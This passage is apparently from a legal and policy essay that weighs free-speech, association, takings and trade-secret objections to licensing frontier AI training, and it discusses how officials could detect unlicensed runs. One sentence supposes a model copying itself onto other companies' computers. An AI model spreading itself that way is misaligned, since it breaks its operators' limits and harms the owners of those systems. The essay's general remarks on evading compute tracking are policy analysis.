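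Opponents of a training license can point to the English licensing law of 1662, which shaped later hostility to prior restraint. It controlled presses as well as books, limiting the number of master printers and requiring notice before anyone set up a press. A government that can prevent presses from being built can suppress pamphlets without banning them. This is a serious objection to a training license that officials can refuse at will, or that only a few favored companies can get. It has less force against a license open to anyone who meets published security standards, because the 1662 law was meant to control what people read, and a press could only be used for printing.

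Licensing training rather than release makes a law much easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, but only if the criteria are limited to theft, containment and the ability to stop the run. That advantage disappears if officials refuse a run because of what the model might later say, or make the developer promise never to publish. A law that licenses both training and release should do so in separate provisions and state that each can stand alone, so that a court could strike down the release license and leave the training license in force.

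## Freedom of association

A license that deals only with theft, containment and the ability to stop a training run may restrain no speech, but it still restrains people who want to work together. The First Amendment does not mention association, but the Supreme Court has inferred a right to it because people can't speak, worship or petition effectively if the government can stop them from joining others to do so. The right protects some kinds of groups more than others.

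### Intimate, expressive and commercial groups

The leading case concerned the Jaycees, a national club for young businessmen that admitted women only as non-voting associates. Two Minnesota chapters made women full members, and the national club threatened to revoke their charters. The chapters sued under a state law against discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled against the national club without dissent, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Roberts v. United States Jaycees (1984)*.

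Justice Brennan's opinion described two kinds of protected association. Intimate association covers close personal relationships such as marriage, which the state can seldom disturb. The Jaycees did not qualify because their chapters were "large and basically unselective groups", a phrase the First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes. Expressive association means joining with others to speak or to exercise other First Amendment rights. The state may restrict it only to serve a compelling interest that is unrelated to suppressing ideas and can't be achieved by significantly less restrictive means. Brennan saw no evidence that women members would change what the Jaycees said, and he considered ending sex discrimination a compelling interest anyway.

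Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but would first have asked whether a group was mainly expressive or mainly commercial. According to EBSCO, she thought a commercial association could claim "only minimal constitutional protection". Her test is hard to apply to a group that both sells things and campaigns.

In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), the Court ruled five to four that the Scouts could exclude a gay assistant scoutmaster despite New Jersey's law against discrimination. The majority held that a group does not have to exist to spread a message to receive First Amendment protection, and it deferred to the Scouts' account of what would undermine their message. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reads *Dale* as implicitly preferring O'Connor's approach to Brennan's. That reading may go too far, since the majority drew on her opinion without adopting her test.

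### The argument from joint action

An opponent of licensing can argue that each of us may study machine learning, write training code and run it, and that people may do together whatever each of them may do alone. On this view, a state that makes them ask permission to do these things together takes away a freedom they already had.

The first premise is true of ordinary research, but not of the training runs that need a license. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to individuals as well as companies, so even a billionaire working alone would need permission for such a run. The opponent can answer that a large run is only the sum of many small runs, each lawful on its own. A single chip of the kind in the earlier example would take about 7,900 years to reach the threshold, but 100,000 people contributing one chip each would reach it in 29 days if the connections between them were fast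 enough.

The argument then depends on the second premise, which American law has never accepted as a general rule. Two competing shops may each raise their prices, but agreeing to do so is a crime. In *City of Dallas v. Stanglin* (1989), a case about licensed dance halls for teenagers, the Supreme Court said that the Constitution contains no general right to gather socially.

Illinois went further and required a license for an association itself. An 1879 law forbade any "body of men" outside the official forces to associate as a military company, or to drill or parade with arms in a town, without the governor's permission. The law exempted students at institutions that taught military science, according to the Illinois Supreme Court's *Dunne v. People*. Herman Presser was fined $10 for leading armed members of a socialist workers' group through Chicago, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's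 *Presser v. People of State of Ill*. Presumably each marcher could have owned a rifle and walked down the same street alone. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Presser's conviction in 1886.

*Presser* is a weak precedent on association because the Court decided it while still believing that the First and Second Amendments did not bind the states. Halbrook (1999), in *The Right of Workers to Assemble and to Bear Arms*, calls it the last holdout against applying the Bill of Rights to the states. The Court extended the right of assembly to the states in 1937. But in 2008 it still read *Presser* as allowing a state to prohibit private armies, so that part of the ruling survives.

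Defenders of licensing can reply to the argument from joint action that pooling chips and skill creates a hazard that hardly anyone could create alone. The reply is sound, but governments have abused similar reasoning. In 1806 a Philadelphia jury convicted shoemakers of criminal conspiracy for jointly refusing to work below a certain wage, though each was free to refuse alone. Any group can do more than its members can separately, which is usually why they joined, so the state has to identify a danger other than the group's power to persuade or bargain. A model that can break into other companies' computers is such a danger. Basing the license requirement on the number of computing operations, rather than the number of people, also makes it clear that the offense is training without a license, not association.

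### Lists of members and supporters

Even if the state may license a training run, it can't demand the name of everyone behind it. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organization, from the state and demanded its membership lists. Members whose names became public faced violence and the loss of their jobs. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the organization could keep the lists secret, because disclosing members' names can deter people from joining as effectively as a ban.

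The Court extended this protection to donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. California required charities to give the attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors each year. The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires such a demand to be substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it. According to Justia's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court found a "dramatic mismatch" between the demand and its purpose. California said it wanted to catch fraud, but it did not use the lists to begin investigations and could ask for particular names when needed. SCOTUSblog notes that only three justices joined the part of the opinion that chose exacting scrutiny over the stricter alternative, so a future challenger can still argue for more protection.

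The latest case makes these demands easier to challenge. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a religious organization that counsels pregnant women, for 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses and employers of everyone who had donated except through one particular webpage. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* that the group could sue in federal court without waiting for a state judge to enforce the subpoena. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) explains that the injury begins when officials make the demand, and that a promise to keep the names from the public doesn't cure it. The principle does not favor one political side. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It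 Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) reports that even the ACLU backed the group.

A licensing office has good reason to ask some questions about money, because a hostile government could pay for a training run to obtain the weights. It could ask who can access the weights and which funders have acquired rights over the model. If it asked an advocacy group for every donor, it would mostly collect names it had no use for, as California did. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court reinforces donor privacy protections permitting immediate federal court challenge* (2026) describes the ruling's implications for universities and hospitals too.

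Here, association law lets the group protect its supporters even if a court decides that training is not speech, because the state would still be burdening their relationship with the group. Under property law, the group could at best get compensation for the list, which would not help a donor whose employer had seen it.

### Registration before recruiting

A Texas law of 1943 required paid union organizers to get a card from a state official before asking anyone to join. The official had no discretion to refuse. R. J. Thomas, the president of the United Auto Workers, traveled to Texas to address oil workers. About six hours before the meeting, he received a court order forbidding him to recruit without a card. He spoke to some 300 people anyway, urged them to join the union and invited one man by name. A judge sentenced him to three days in jail and a $100 fine. His case reached the U.S.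 Supreme Court as *Thomas v. Collins* (1945).

The Supreme Court overturned the punishment, five to four. Texas had argued that organizing was a business and that the card merely identified the organizer. The majority answered that the First Amendment still applies to someone engaged in business, though states may regulate unions. It also held that nobody should have to register before making a public speech in support of a lawful cause, but suggested that a state could require registration once the speaker started collecting money.

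Under *Thomas*, the government cannot require people to register before they ask others to join them, even though registration is normally a lighter burden than a license. A license requirement may still be lawful if it applies to the dangerous activity itself. A statute should therefore require permission before a training run begins, not before someone posts an invitation to take part. Hawley's S. 2938 could conflict with *Thomas* because a public appeal for volunteers might be enough of a step toward a training run to make someone a developer under the bill.

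### Four groups that might want a license

A commercial laboratory has the weakest claim. It pays its staff and sells what they make, and its investors are not supporters whose names the *NAACP* cases were meant to protect. Requiring better locks on its data center would not change what it can say or whom it can say it with. This is true even of Anthropic, which could say that it also has a public mission and campaigns for particular policies. A laboratory would have a stronger claim if the license made it pay dues to an industry body that lobbies. In 1990 the Court let California require lawyers to join the state bar, but not to pay for its political campaigns.

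A university group is harder to classify, since teaching and publishing are expressive. A training license would leave its members free to teach, publish and admit new colleagues. A condition that excluded all foreign students from the project would affect their association more directly, and the government would have to explain why limiting who could copy the weights was not enough. On-site evaluators would be a smaller problem. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a statute that made their universities admit military recruiters or lose federal money. The Court ruled against them without dissent, partly because recruiters visit a school for a limited purpose and do not become members of it.

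Suppose that volunteers train an open-source model across a million homes, each with a graphics card a tenth as fast as the data center chips in the earlier example. In theory, their combined computing power would match that of the 100,000-chip cluster. Home internet connections are probably too slow to keep so many cards busy, so this is mostly a problem for the future. But even with faster connections, the project could hardly meet the usual license conditions. The weights can't be protected from theft if every volunteer is free to copy them, and nobody may be able to stop the run.

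The volunteers could fairly complain that companies can get a license but a group organized like theirs cannot. A court might well accept that their project is an expressive association, since it is meant to show that AI can be built in the open. The court would probably uphold the license anyway, because its conditions address theft and loss of control, and the volunteers could still meet, publish code and train smaller models. It would be much less likely to let officials collect a million names, since officials could instead ask for the names of the few people who coordinate the training run.

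An advocacy group has the strongest claim, for example an environmental group that trains a model to answer questions as its members would. Under *Dale*, a court would largely accept the group's own view of its message and of what would damage that message. But the group could adapt an existing open model with a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so it would need permission only if the law also covered small changes to large models, as the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. Teaching an existing model to argue for wind farms adds little danger, so the state would struggle to justify stopping it.

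### Vetting and reporting

A license could require background checks for anyone with access to the model weights. Asking about theft convictions, heavy debts or work for a foreign government raises little legal difficulty, but asking about memberships is riskier, and the old Supreme Court cases on it conflict. In *Beilan v. Board of Education* (1958), the Court upheld the dismissal of a teacher who would not answer questions about belonging to a communist group. The First Amendment Encyclopedia says the ruling "glossed over" the First Amendment. Two years later, in *Shelton v. Tucker*, the Court struck down an Arkansas law that made teachers list every organization they belonged to or gave money to. It accepted that the state could investigate a teacher's fitness but found this method too sweeping.

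The closest precedent is *United States v. Robel* (1967). Eugene Robel, a machinist at a Seattle shipyard, belonged to the Communist Party, and Congress had made it a crime for party members to work at designated defense plants. The Court struck the law down because it covered nonsensitive jobs and passive members who did not share the party's unlawful aims. It did not deny that Congress could keep spies and saboteurs out of sensitive posts.

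A license might bar members of groups that campaign to halt AI development from working on licensed runs, for fear of sabotage. That condition would be too broad in two ways, because most members would never sabotage anything and many laboratory employees never touch the weights. Without it, officials could still exclude a particular engineer who had helped plan a break-in.

Rules that protect whistleblowers limit whom an organization can expel. A company has only a weak objection to such rules, as the Jaycees had to admitting women. An advocacy group might claim a right to remove disloyal members, and under *Dale* it could probably dismiss a spokesman who publicly opposed its cause. But an engineer who tells officials that someone has copied a model's weights is not disputing the group's message. The protection should cover reports about safety, but not leaks of donor lists or campaign plans.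 Likewise, a license could require staff to report security breaches, but not their colleagues' politics.

### A ten-year ban and the end of a company

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would reportedly let the government ban individual employees from the industry for ten years, which would usually end a career in AI. A banned engineer could object that the ban keeps her from the colleagues of her choice, but that argument adds little if those colleagues work for a business. She would do better to demand fair notice, a hearing and proof of what she did.

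The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people or an identifiable group without a trial. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Court relied on this rule to strike down a law that made it a crime for Communist Party members to serve as union officers. Five years earlier, it had upheld a New York law that in effect kept convicted felons out of office in waterfront unions. A ban on an engineer would therefore probably survive a challenge if it followed a finding that the engineer had knowingly broken the law, but a ban on everyone who had worked for an offending company would very likely fail.

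Association law matters more if "the industry" includes unpaid work. A ban on controlling licensed training runs protects the public from someone who has shown she can't be trusted with them. But if she also can't join a volunteer project, speak at a conference or work for a group that campaigns on AI policy, the ban would cut her off from expressive associations for ten years, with little gain in safety.

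For companies, the same bill includes a "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, would force a company to dissolve, give up its charter and stop doing business permanently. The owners of a commercial laboratory could dispute the value of their shares and the fairness of the process, but they have no strong associational right to keep a particular corporation in existence. Its former employees could start another and apply for a new license, unless they were also banned.

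Dissolving an advocacy group or a learned society would be much harder to defend. Alabama kept the NAACP out of the state from 1956 until 1964, when the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the state's reasons. In 2022 a New York judge dismissed the state attorney general's attempt to dissolve the National Rifle Association over its executives' spending. He thought less drastic remedies could deal with the misconduct, and noted that dissolution might impinge on the speech and assembly rights of millions of members. If the environmental group in the earlier example trained a dangerous model without a license, officials could ask a court to order the model deleted and bar the group from training another, without needing to close its magazine and local branches.

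## Property in chips, weights and trade secrets

An order to delete a model would destroy something its developer paid for, and refusing a training license can immediately reduce a data center's value. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation", and it binds the states too. Since government may take property if it pays, the clause is more likely to make some conditions of a training license expensive than to block the license itself.

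### What a developer owns

Chips and data centers are ordinary property. A developer that rents computing power has a weaker claim than one that owns its chips. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel plant's entire output, and a customer lost a contract to buy steel at a good price. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it (Meltz, *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, 2015). A laboratory whose cloud provider could no longer host its training run would probably have no takings claim either.

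Weights are harder to classify, because owning the disk doesn't stop anyone else from using a copy. Musser explains that copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover only specific inventions, and most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing and accumulated know-how. Developers therefore rely on trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The same law protects training methods.

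A trade secret stops being property once it becomes public, so a developer that publishes its weights gives up most of any later takings claim over them. A duty to guard the weights helps preserve the developer's property in them.

A license could become valuable, especially if officials granted only a few. But the government probably wouldn't have to pay for that value if it took the license away. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government condemned a rancher's land, which was worth more because he also leased federal grazing land next door. The Supreme Court held that the government did not owe him the extra value. Vann's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) gives the general rule that government need not pay for value it creates itself. A license holder would still have a right to fair procedure, and European human rights law goes further by treating some licenses as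 possessions.

### Three tests for a taking

Until 1922 the Supreme Court applied the Takings Clause only when government seized or invaded property. That year, in a case about a Pennsylvania ban on coal mining that might make houses sink, Justice Holmes wrote that a regulation that "goes too far" is also a taking. Courts now use one test for physical intrusion, another for a total loss of value and a third for nearly everything else.

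A permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, however small. The Court held this in 1982 about cable television equipment that took up roughly one and a half cubic feet on the outside of a New York apartment building. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court extended the rule to temporary visits, holding six to three that union organizers' right of access to a strawberry nursery in northern California was a taking.

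Justice Breyer's dissent listed government inspections that the ruling in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* might endanger, from food checks to preschool visits, according to Lewis & Clark Law School. Chief Justice Roberts pointed to the exception for inspections under permits and licenses, as Howe reports in *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access*. OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* adds that, under the ruling, isolated trespasses and entries that longstanding property law already allowed are not takings.

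A training license could use *Cedar Point*'s exception for permits to let inspectors into a data center. A developer might cite the raisin growers' victory in *Horne* to argue that permission to use its own chips is not a benefit. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, reads *Cedar Point* as also allowing access that averts a risk to the public. That seems a safer basis for inspections because it depends on the danger of the training run, not on whether permission to train is a benefit.

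The second test comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots. The state then banned building on them, and a trial court found that the ban had made them worthless. The Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economic use of land is a taking, even if the legislature says it is preventing harm. The state can avoid paying only if existing property or nuisance law already prohibited what the owner wanted to do.

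*Lucas* may not help AI developers much, because it concerned land. Justice Scalia wrote in that case that the owner of movable property ought to know that new regulation might make it worthless. Courts have not settled whether that remark rules out the total-loss test for property such as model weights.

Most disputes fall under the third test, from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build a 53-story office tower on top of the station. The Court weighed the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the station still earned a reasonable return.

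### A refused run

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a cluster for a frontier training run, and officials refuse the license because the company's security is poor. The company can still use the chips to train smaller models or run existing ones, or rent the cluster out, and a buyer would pay $700 million for the cluster for those uses. Because nobody has occupied the building and the cluster still has value, the company's takings claim would have to rely on the *Penn Central* test.

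A 30% loss is small by the standards of these cases:

| Property | Value before | Value after | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas's beach lots | $975,000 (price paid) | Nothing, as the trial court found | 100% | A taking, unless existing law already forbade building |
| Hadacheck's brickyard | $800,000 | $60,000 | 92.5% | Ban upheld |
| Land zoned for housing in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926) | $10,000 an acre | $2,500 an acre | 75% | Zoning law upheld |
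| The cluster in this example | $1 billion | $700 million | 30% | Probably no taking |

Joseph Hadacheck bought land near Los Angeles for its clay and built a brickworks on it. The city later annexed the area and banned brickmaking in his district. Quimbee's *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* gives the land's value as up to $800,000 for commercial use and less than $60,000 for houses. Hadacheck kept making bricks and was arrested. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban, reasoning that private interests must sometimes yield to a growing city.

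Hadacheck also complained that the ban was really meant to protect his competitors. One councilman behind the ban had invested in land near another brickyard that it closed. The Court thought the charge of favoritism too elusive to consider. A small AI company might make the same complaint about a licensing law that its larger rivals had lobbied for, and *Hadacheck* suggests that judges would be reluctant to investigate.

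The government shouldn't rely too heavily on this case, though. The Court decided it seven years before recognizing that regulation alone could be a taking, and asked only whether the city had used its police power arbitrarily. It also left open whether the city could have banned digging the clay. In *Lucas*, the Court acknowledged that an owner who loses 95% of a property's value might get nothing while one who loses all of it gets full compensation, but said the first owner could still seek compensation under the *Penn Central* test. A company that lost 92.5% of a cluster's value might therefore win today, though one that lost 30% almost certainly would not.

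The date of the investment matters too. A company that bought its chips before Congress considered any licensing bill could argue that it never expected to need permission, and might cite President Trump's order of June 2026, which disclaimed mandatory licensing. That argument has some force against a sudden ban but not much against a license, because senators and industry leaders have publicly discussed licensing since 2023. A president's order also does not commit Congress.

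If the company argued that it had lost the whole value of the training run, a judge would probably still measure the loss as 30% of the cluster. In *Penn Central* the Court refused to treat the air above the station as separate property. It applied similar reasoning to time in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), which concerned almost three years of building bans around a lake. The Court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, because the land keeps its value for the years afterwards.

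Unlike lakeside land, chips lose value as they age. If a $1 billion cluster loses its value evenly over five years, it loses about $550,000 a day, nearly $50 million over ninety idle days, and $600 million over three idle years. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could therefore raise a more serious claim than a single refusal, especially if it lasted for years and the company could not find other work for the chips.

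Even so, the government would have a useful precedent. In the Second World War it ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more urgent work. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that this was not a taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. The case is weaker authority for a peacetime pause, since the Court stressed that the restriction was a temporary wartime measure. The Court did find a taking when the government seized a coal mine and ran it to prevent a strike. Congress would therefore have to pay the owners if it nationalized a laboratory, an option S. 2938's planners would have to consider.

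### An order to delete finished weights

If the company finished its training run lawfully and a new statute then ordered it to delete the weights, it would keep its chips but lose a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

A ban on selling the model would be much easier to defend than a requirement to delete it. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders in Native American artifacts challenged a federal ban on selling eagle feathers, including feathers they had acquired legally. The Court found no taking because the traders could still keep the feathers, give them away or charge people to see them. A developer that may not release a model can likewise still use it for research, if the statute allows that, whereas deletion would leave it with no use of the model.

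A developer would argue that this is a total loss under *Lucas*. The government could answer with Justice Scalia's remark about movable property, or argue that the weights are only part of a larger asset, because a company that still has its code and data can repeat the run. But the company would need a license to repeat it, and the office might refuse. If the model was harmless and the company had broken no rule, a court should probably find a taking.

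A takings claim is weaker if the model is dangerous, because under *Lucas* the government owes nothing for stopping a use that nuisance law already prohibited when the owner acquired the property. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which treats the company's testing practices as a public nuisance, could therefore affect takings law as well. If the state wins, later developers will find it harder to claim that they ever had a right to run such tests. But a judge would still have to find that a particular model endangers people, because crossing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is not in itself a nuisance.

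The state may also destroy one person's property to save another's. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards. The state paid for the felling but not for the value of the trees, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. In 1952 the Court held that the government owed nothing for oil terminals that the American army had blown up in Manila to keep them from advancing Japanese troops.

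In an emergency, officials may act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Court let Chicago's inspectors destroy poultry they considered spoiled, because the owner could sue afterwards if the meat had been sound. These cases would support immediately deleting a model that was copying itself onto other companies' computers. They give less support for deleting weights on a disconnected disk, because officials could seal the disk and hold a hearing first.

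If a developer won, compensation would be hard to calculate. Courts usually award the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and according to Vann they exclude an owner's speculative schemes. Developers seldom sell frontier weights outright, so there are few sale prices to compare. The Court has also resisted using the cost of a substitute, so a company that spent $500 million on a training run could not simply claim $500 million.

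### Secrets and the duty to publish

Disclosure can destroy a trade secret, as xAI argued in December 2025 against AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries. The law covers twelve topics, including who owns the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. In its motion, xAI claimed that the law took its own property, but did not argue that every developer would suffer a taking.

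Judge Jesus Bernal let the case continue, but on March 4, 2026 he refused to suspend the law in the meantime. He accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but xAI had described its secrets in a "generalized, abstract" way, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). He saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success.

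The ruling therefore leaves largely open how a court would treat a company that identifies its secrets precisely, which xAI could do in a sealed filing. Its case would still be difficult because Anthropic and OpenAI have already published summaries under the law, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, so a developer can apparently comply without ruining itself. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where a free speech institute at Columbia University filed a brief on July 22 arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

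The First Circuit struck down a more demanding law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. Musser calls this the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret formula destroys all its value, as in *Lucas*. The other thought the total-loss rule from *Lucas* applied only to land but found a taking under *Penn Central*.

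The Supreme Court had earlier upheld a disclosure requirement, however, in *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919). A syrup maker with a secret formula objected to listing its ingredients on the label, and the Court held that nobody has a constitutional right to sell goods without telling buyers what is in them. Requiring a short summary of training data resembles that labeling requirement. Requiring a developer to publish the exact mixture of data and the settings of a training run would be much closer to the tobacco law, because a competitor could use them to build the same product.

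Musser's advice not to promise secrecy suits some filings better than others. A licensing office needs detailed descriptions of a developer's defenses, and a developer that expects officials to publish them will write as vaguely as it can. Publication would also help thieves. It seems better to promise secrecy for security plans and training methods, and to say clearly that officials may publish test results and incident findings.

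His other main suggestion is to include a way to claim compensation. The Massachusetts law had none, which is why the court struck down the whole statute. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent disputes over payment to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court accepted this. An arbitrator could value a disclosed training method while the rest of the licensing system kept operating.

Congress would need such a provision less than a state would. The Tucker Act already lets owners claim compensation from the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which generally awards money rather than issuing injunctions. A developer that won a takings claim against a federal licensing requirement would therefore usually receive compensation, but the requirement would stay in force. Since 2019, owners with claims against a state have been able to sue in federal court without first seeking payment through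 the state's own procedures.

Musser also advises regulators not to treat disclosure as the solution to every problem. A training license could often require a result instead of disclosure. For example, officials could hire a team to try to steal the weights and require the developer to stop them, without anyone publishing how the defenses work.

### The right to compute

Some state legislators want to protect computing much more strongly than the Takings Clause does. Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports such laws, calls Montana's law the first in the world. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar protections.

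The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the ability to own or use "computational resources for lawful purposes". These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. If a government action restricts this ability and infringes rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, a test close to strict scrutiny. The act expressly defines government action to include permits.

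A Montana agency that required a license to train frontier AI would find this standard hard to meet. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, although the act's list of examples mentions only fraud, harmful deepfakes, nuisances from data centers and risk plans for critical infrastructure. But the agency would struggle to show that nothing less restrictive would work. An opponent could point to inspections and fines as alternatives, and to the harmless models that a compute threshold covers. Under the Takings Clause, by contrast, the agency could lawfully cause a 30% loss without showing that its rule was necessary.

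The act binds only state and local bodies, and it states that it does not preempt federal law. A federal licensing requirement for training would therefore still apply in Montana.

The second limit is that the act is an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can repeal or make an exception to. The legislature declared that the right already exists within the property and free expression guarantees of Montana's constitution. That declaration does not bind the state's courts, but if they agreed with it, lawmakers could not remove the right so easily. For now the act mainly restrains agencies, counties and cities.

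The final act is also more permissive than the original bill, which would have required a way to shut down critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The act requires only a risk management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the system.

### The moral argument from ownership

The moral argument behind these laws doesn't depend on any constitution. A developer owns its chips because it bought them, and its engineers work for it by agreement. People may do what they like with their own property unless they violate someone else's rights. Training a model violates nobody's rights. Therefore the state wrongs a developer by forbidding it to train without permission.

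The ownership premise is sound for chips but less secure for training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer that used someone else's books owes the authors money, but that debt doesn't justify requiring it to apply for a safety license.

Many people would reject the second premise because they think the state may also limit property to relieve poverty or protect the landscape. A defender of licensing can accept the premise for the sake of argument, since a training license is meant to protect other people from harm. The dispute is then about whether training violates anyone's rights before an accident happens.

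In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, the philosopher best known for defending strong property rights, asked what people may do to stop an act that only might harm them. Nobody could drive a car if every risk violated someone's rights. But if no risk did, a man could play Russian roulette on a stranger and claim to have done nothing wrong if the gun did not fire. Nozick thought natural rights theory gave no clear way to decide how much risk is too much.

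He also explained why letting people take risks and pay for the damage is not enough. Even if every victim received full compensation, everyone else would have lived in fear without being paid for it. Compensation would also fail after a large enough AI catastrophe, because nobody can compensate the dead and no company could pay for the damage.

Nozick therefore allowed people to prohibit sufficiently dangerous acts, but sometimes required them to compensate the person they stopped. In his example, people may forbid a driver with epilepsy to drive in order to protect themselves. They must compensate him, perhaps by helping to pay for taxis, because driving is a normal part of life and losing it puts him at a serious disadvantage. Nozick did not extend this principle to every lost opportunity. If someone invents an efficient but dangerous manufacturing process, the neighbors may forbid it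 without compensating the inventor for lost profits.

A frontier training run is much more like the factory than the car. Only a handful of companies attempt one, and a company that has to rent out its $1 billion cluster instead is hardly disadvantaged compared with other people. Under Nozick's principle, the state could therefore refuse a dangerous run without compensating the company. A rule that stopped students from adapting existing models would be harder to justify, because modifying software is a common activity. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to some of that work, so Nozick might require the government to compensate the students affected.

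A libertarian can still reply that most runs are safe, and that a license makes careful developers prove their innocence. Nozick's discussion of private justice suggests an answer, because he argued that people may resist punishment under a procedure until someone has shown them that it is reliable, even if it in fact is. Neighbors of a data center could similarly demand evidence that its safeguards are reliable. The analogy is imperfect, since a developer is not trying to punish anyone, but it gives a reason to ask for that evidence before the run starts, though not to refuse a developer who has supplied it.

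## Inspection, penalties and loss of a license

If a developer never applies for a license, officials get no evidence about its safeguards and have to find its training run some other way. They must then prove what happened, impose a penalty large enough to deter violations, and follow a procedure that courts will uphold. A licensing law makes the violation easier to prove, because officials only have to show that a run passed the threshold without a license, not that the model was dangerous.

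### Finding an unlicensed run

To reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 of the chips in the earlier example. Officials could look for them in sales records, since a handful of companies design nearly all such chips. But experience with American export controls suggests that determined buyers can evade this kind of tracking. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

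Cloud providers could report large customers. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but usually not what the customer is using them for. A developer could also rent from several providers under different company names, so someone would have to combine the reports.

With cooling, 32,000 chips draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. The local utility would notice, but it could tell from its meters only that the chips are busy. A company that already runs a popular chatbot could therefore train a model in the same building without drawing much attention.

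The company's employees would still know about a violation. In 2024, *Certified Safe* called for stronger whistleblower protection and urgent research on tracking computing power. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, though the paper does not suggest such payments. Under the same formula, an engineer whose report led to a $90 million fine would receive between $9 million and $27 million.

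There is little public evidence on how often these methods would catch a developer who was trying to hide, so any figure for the chance of detection is a guess. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could eventually check large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. They added that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested.

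Distributed training makes some of these methods less reliable. A developer could spread the 32,000 chips over twenty sites, each of which would draw little more than two megawatts and look like an ordinary small data center. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centers, so the technique works for a company with fast private connections. Training over the public internet is much further behind. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model on machines on three continents, using about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the threshold. Splitting up a run helps to hide it from utilities and satellites, but the developer still has to buy or rent as many chips and pay people who could report it.

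### The surveillance objection

In R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at a pro-market think tank, argues that stopping unpermitted training would take "Orwellian" surveillance. He would be right if officials had to know what every computer was doing.

The usual reply is that officials need to watch only very large clusters. A single chip would need thousands of years to reach the threshold, so nobody has to inspect a student's laptop or a company's server room. For large clusters, officials could ask for the number of chips, their owner and the hours of use, without seeing anyone's data.

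I think this reply succeeds at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Thierer's objection gets much stronger as the threshold falls. Fewer than 1,000 chips could have trained DeepSeek's R1 in 90 days, and many more companies and universities have access to a cluster of that size. A legislature that lowered the threshold to keep up with more efficient training would have to monitor all of them. The legislature could limit the intrusion by writing the minimum cluster size into the statute, so that officials couldn't extend the monitoring on their own.

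### Getting into the data center

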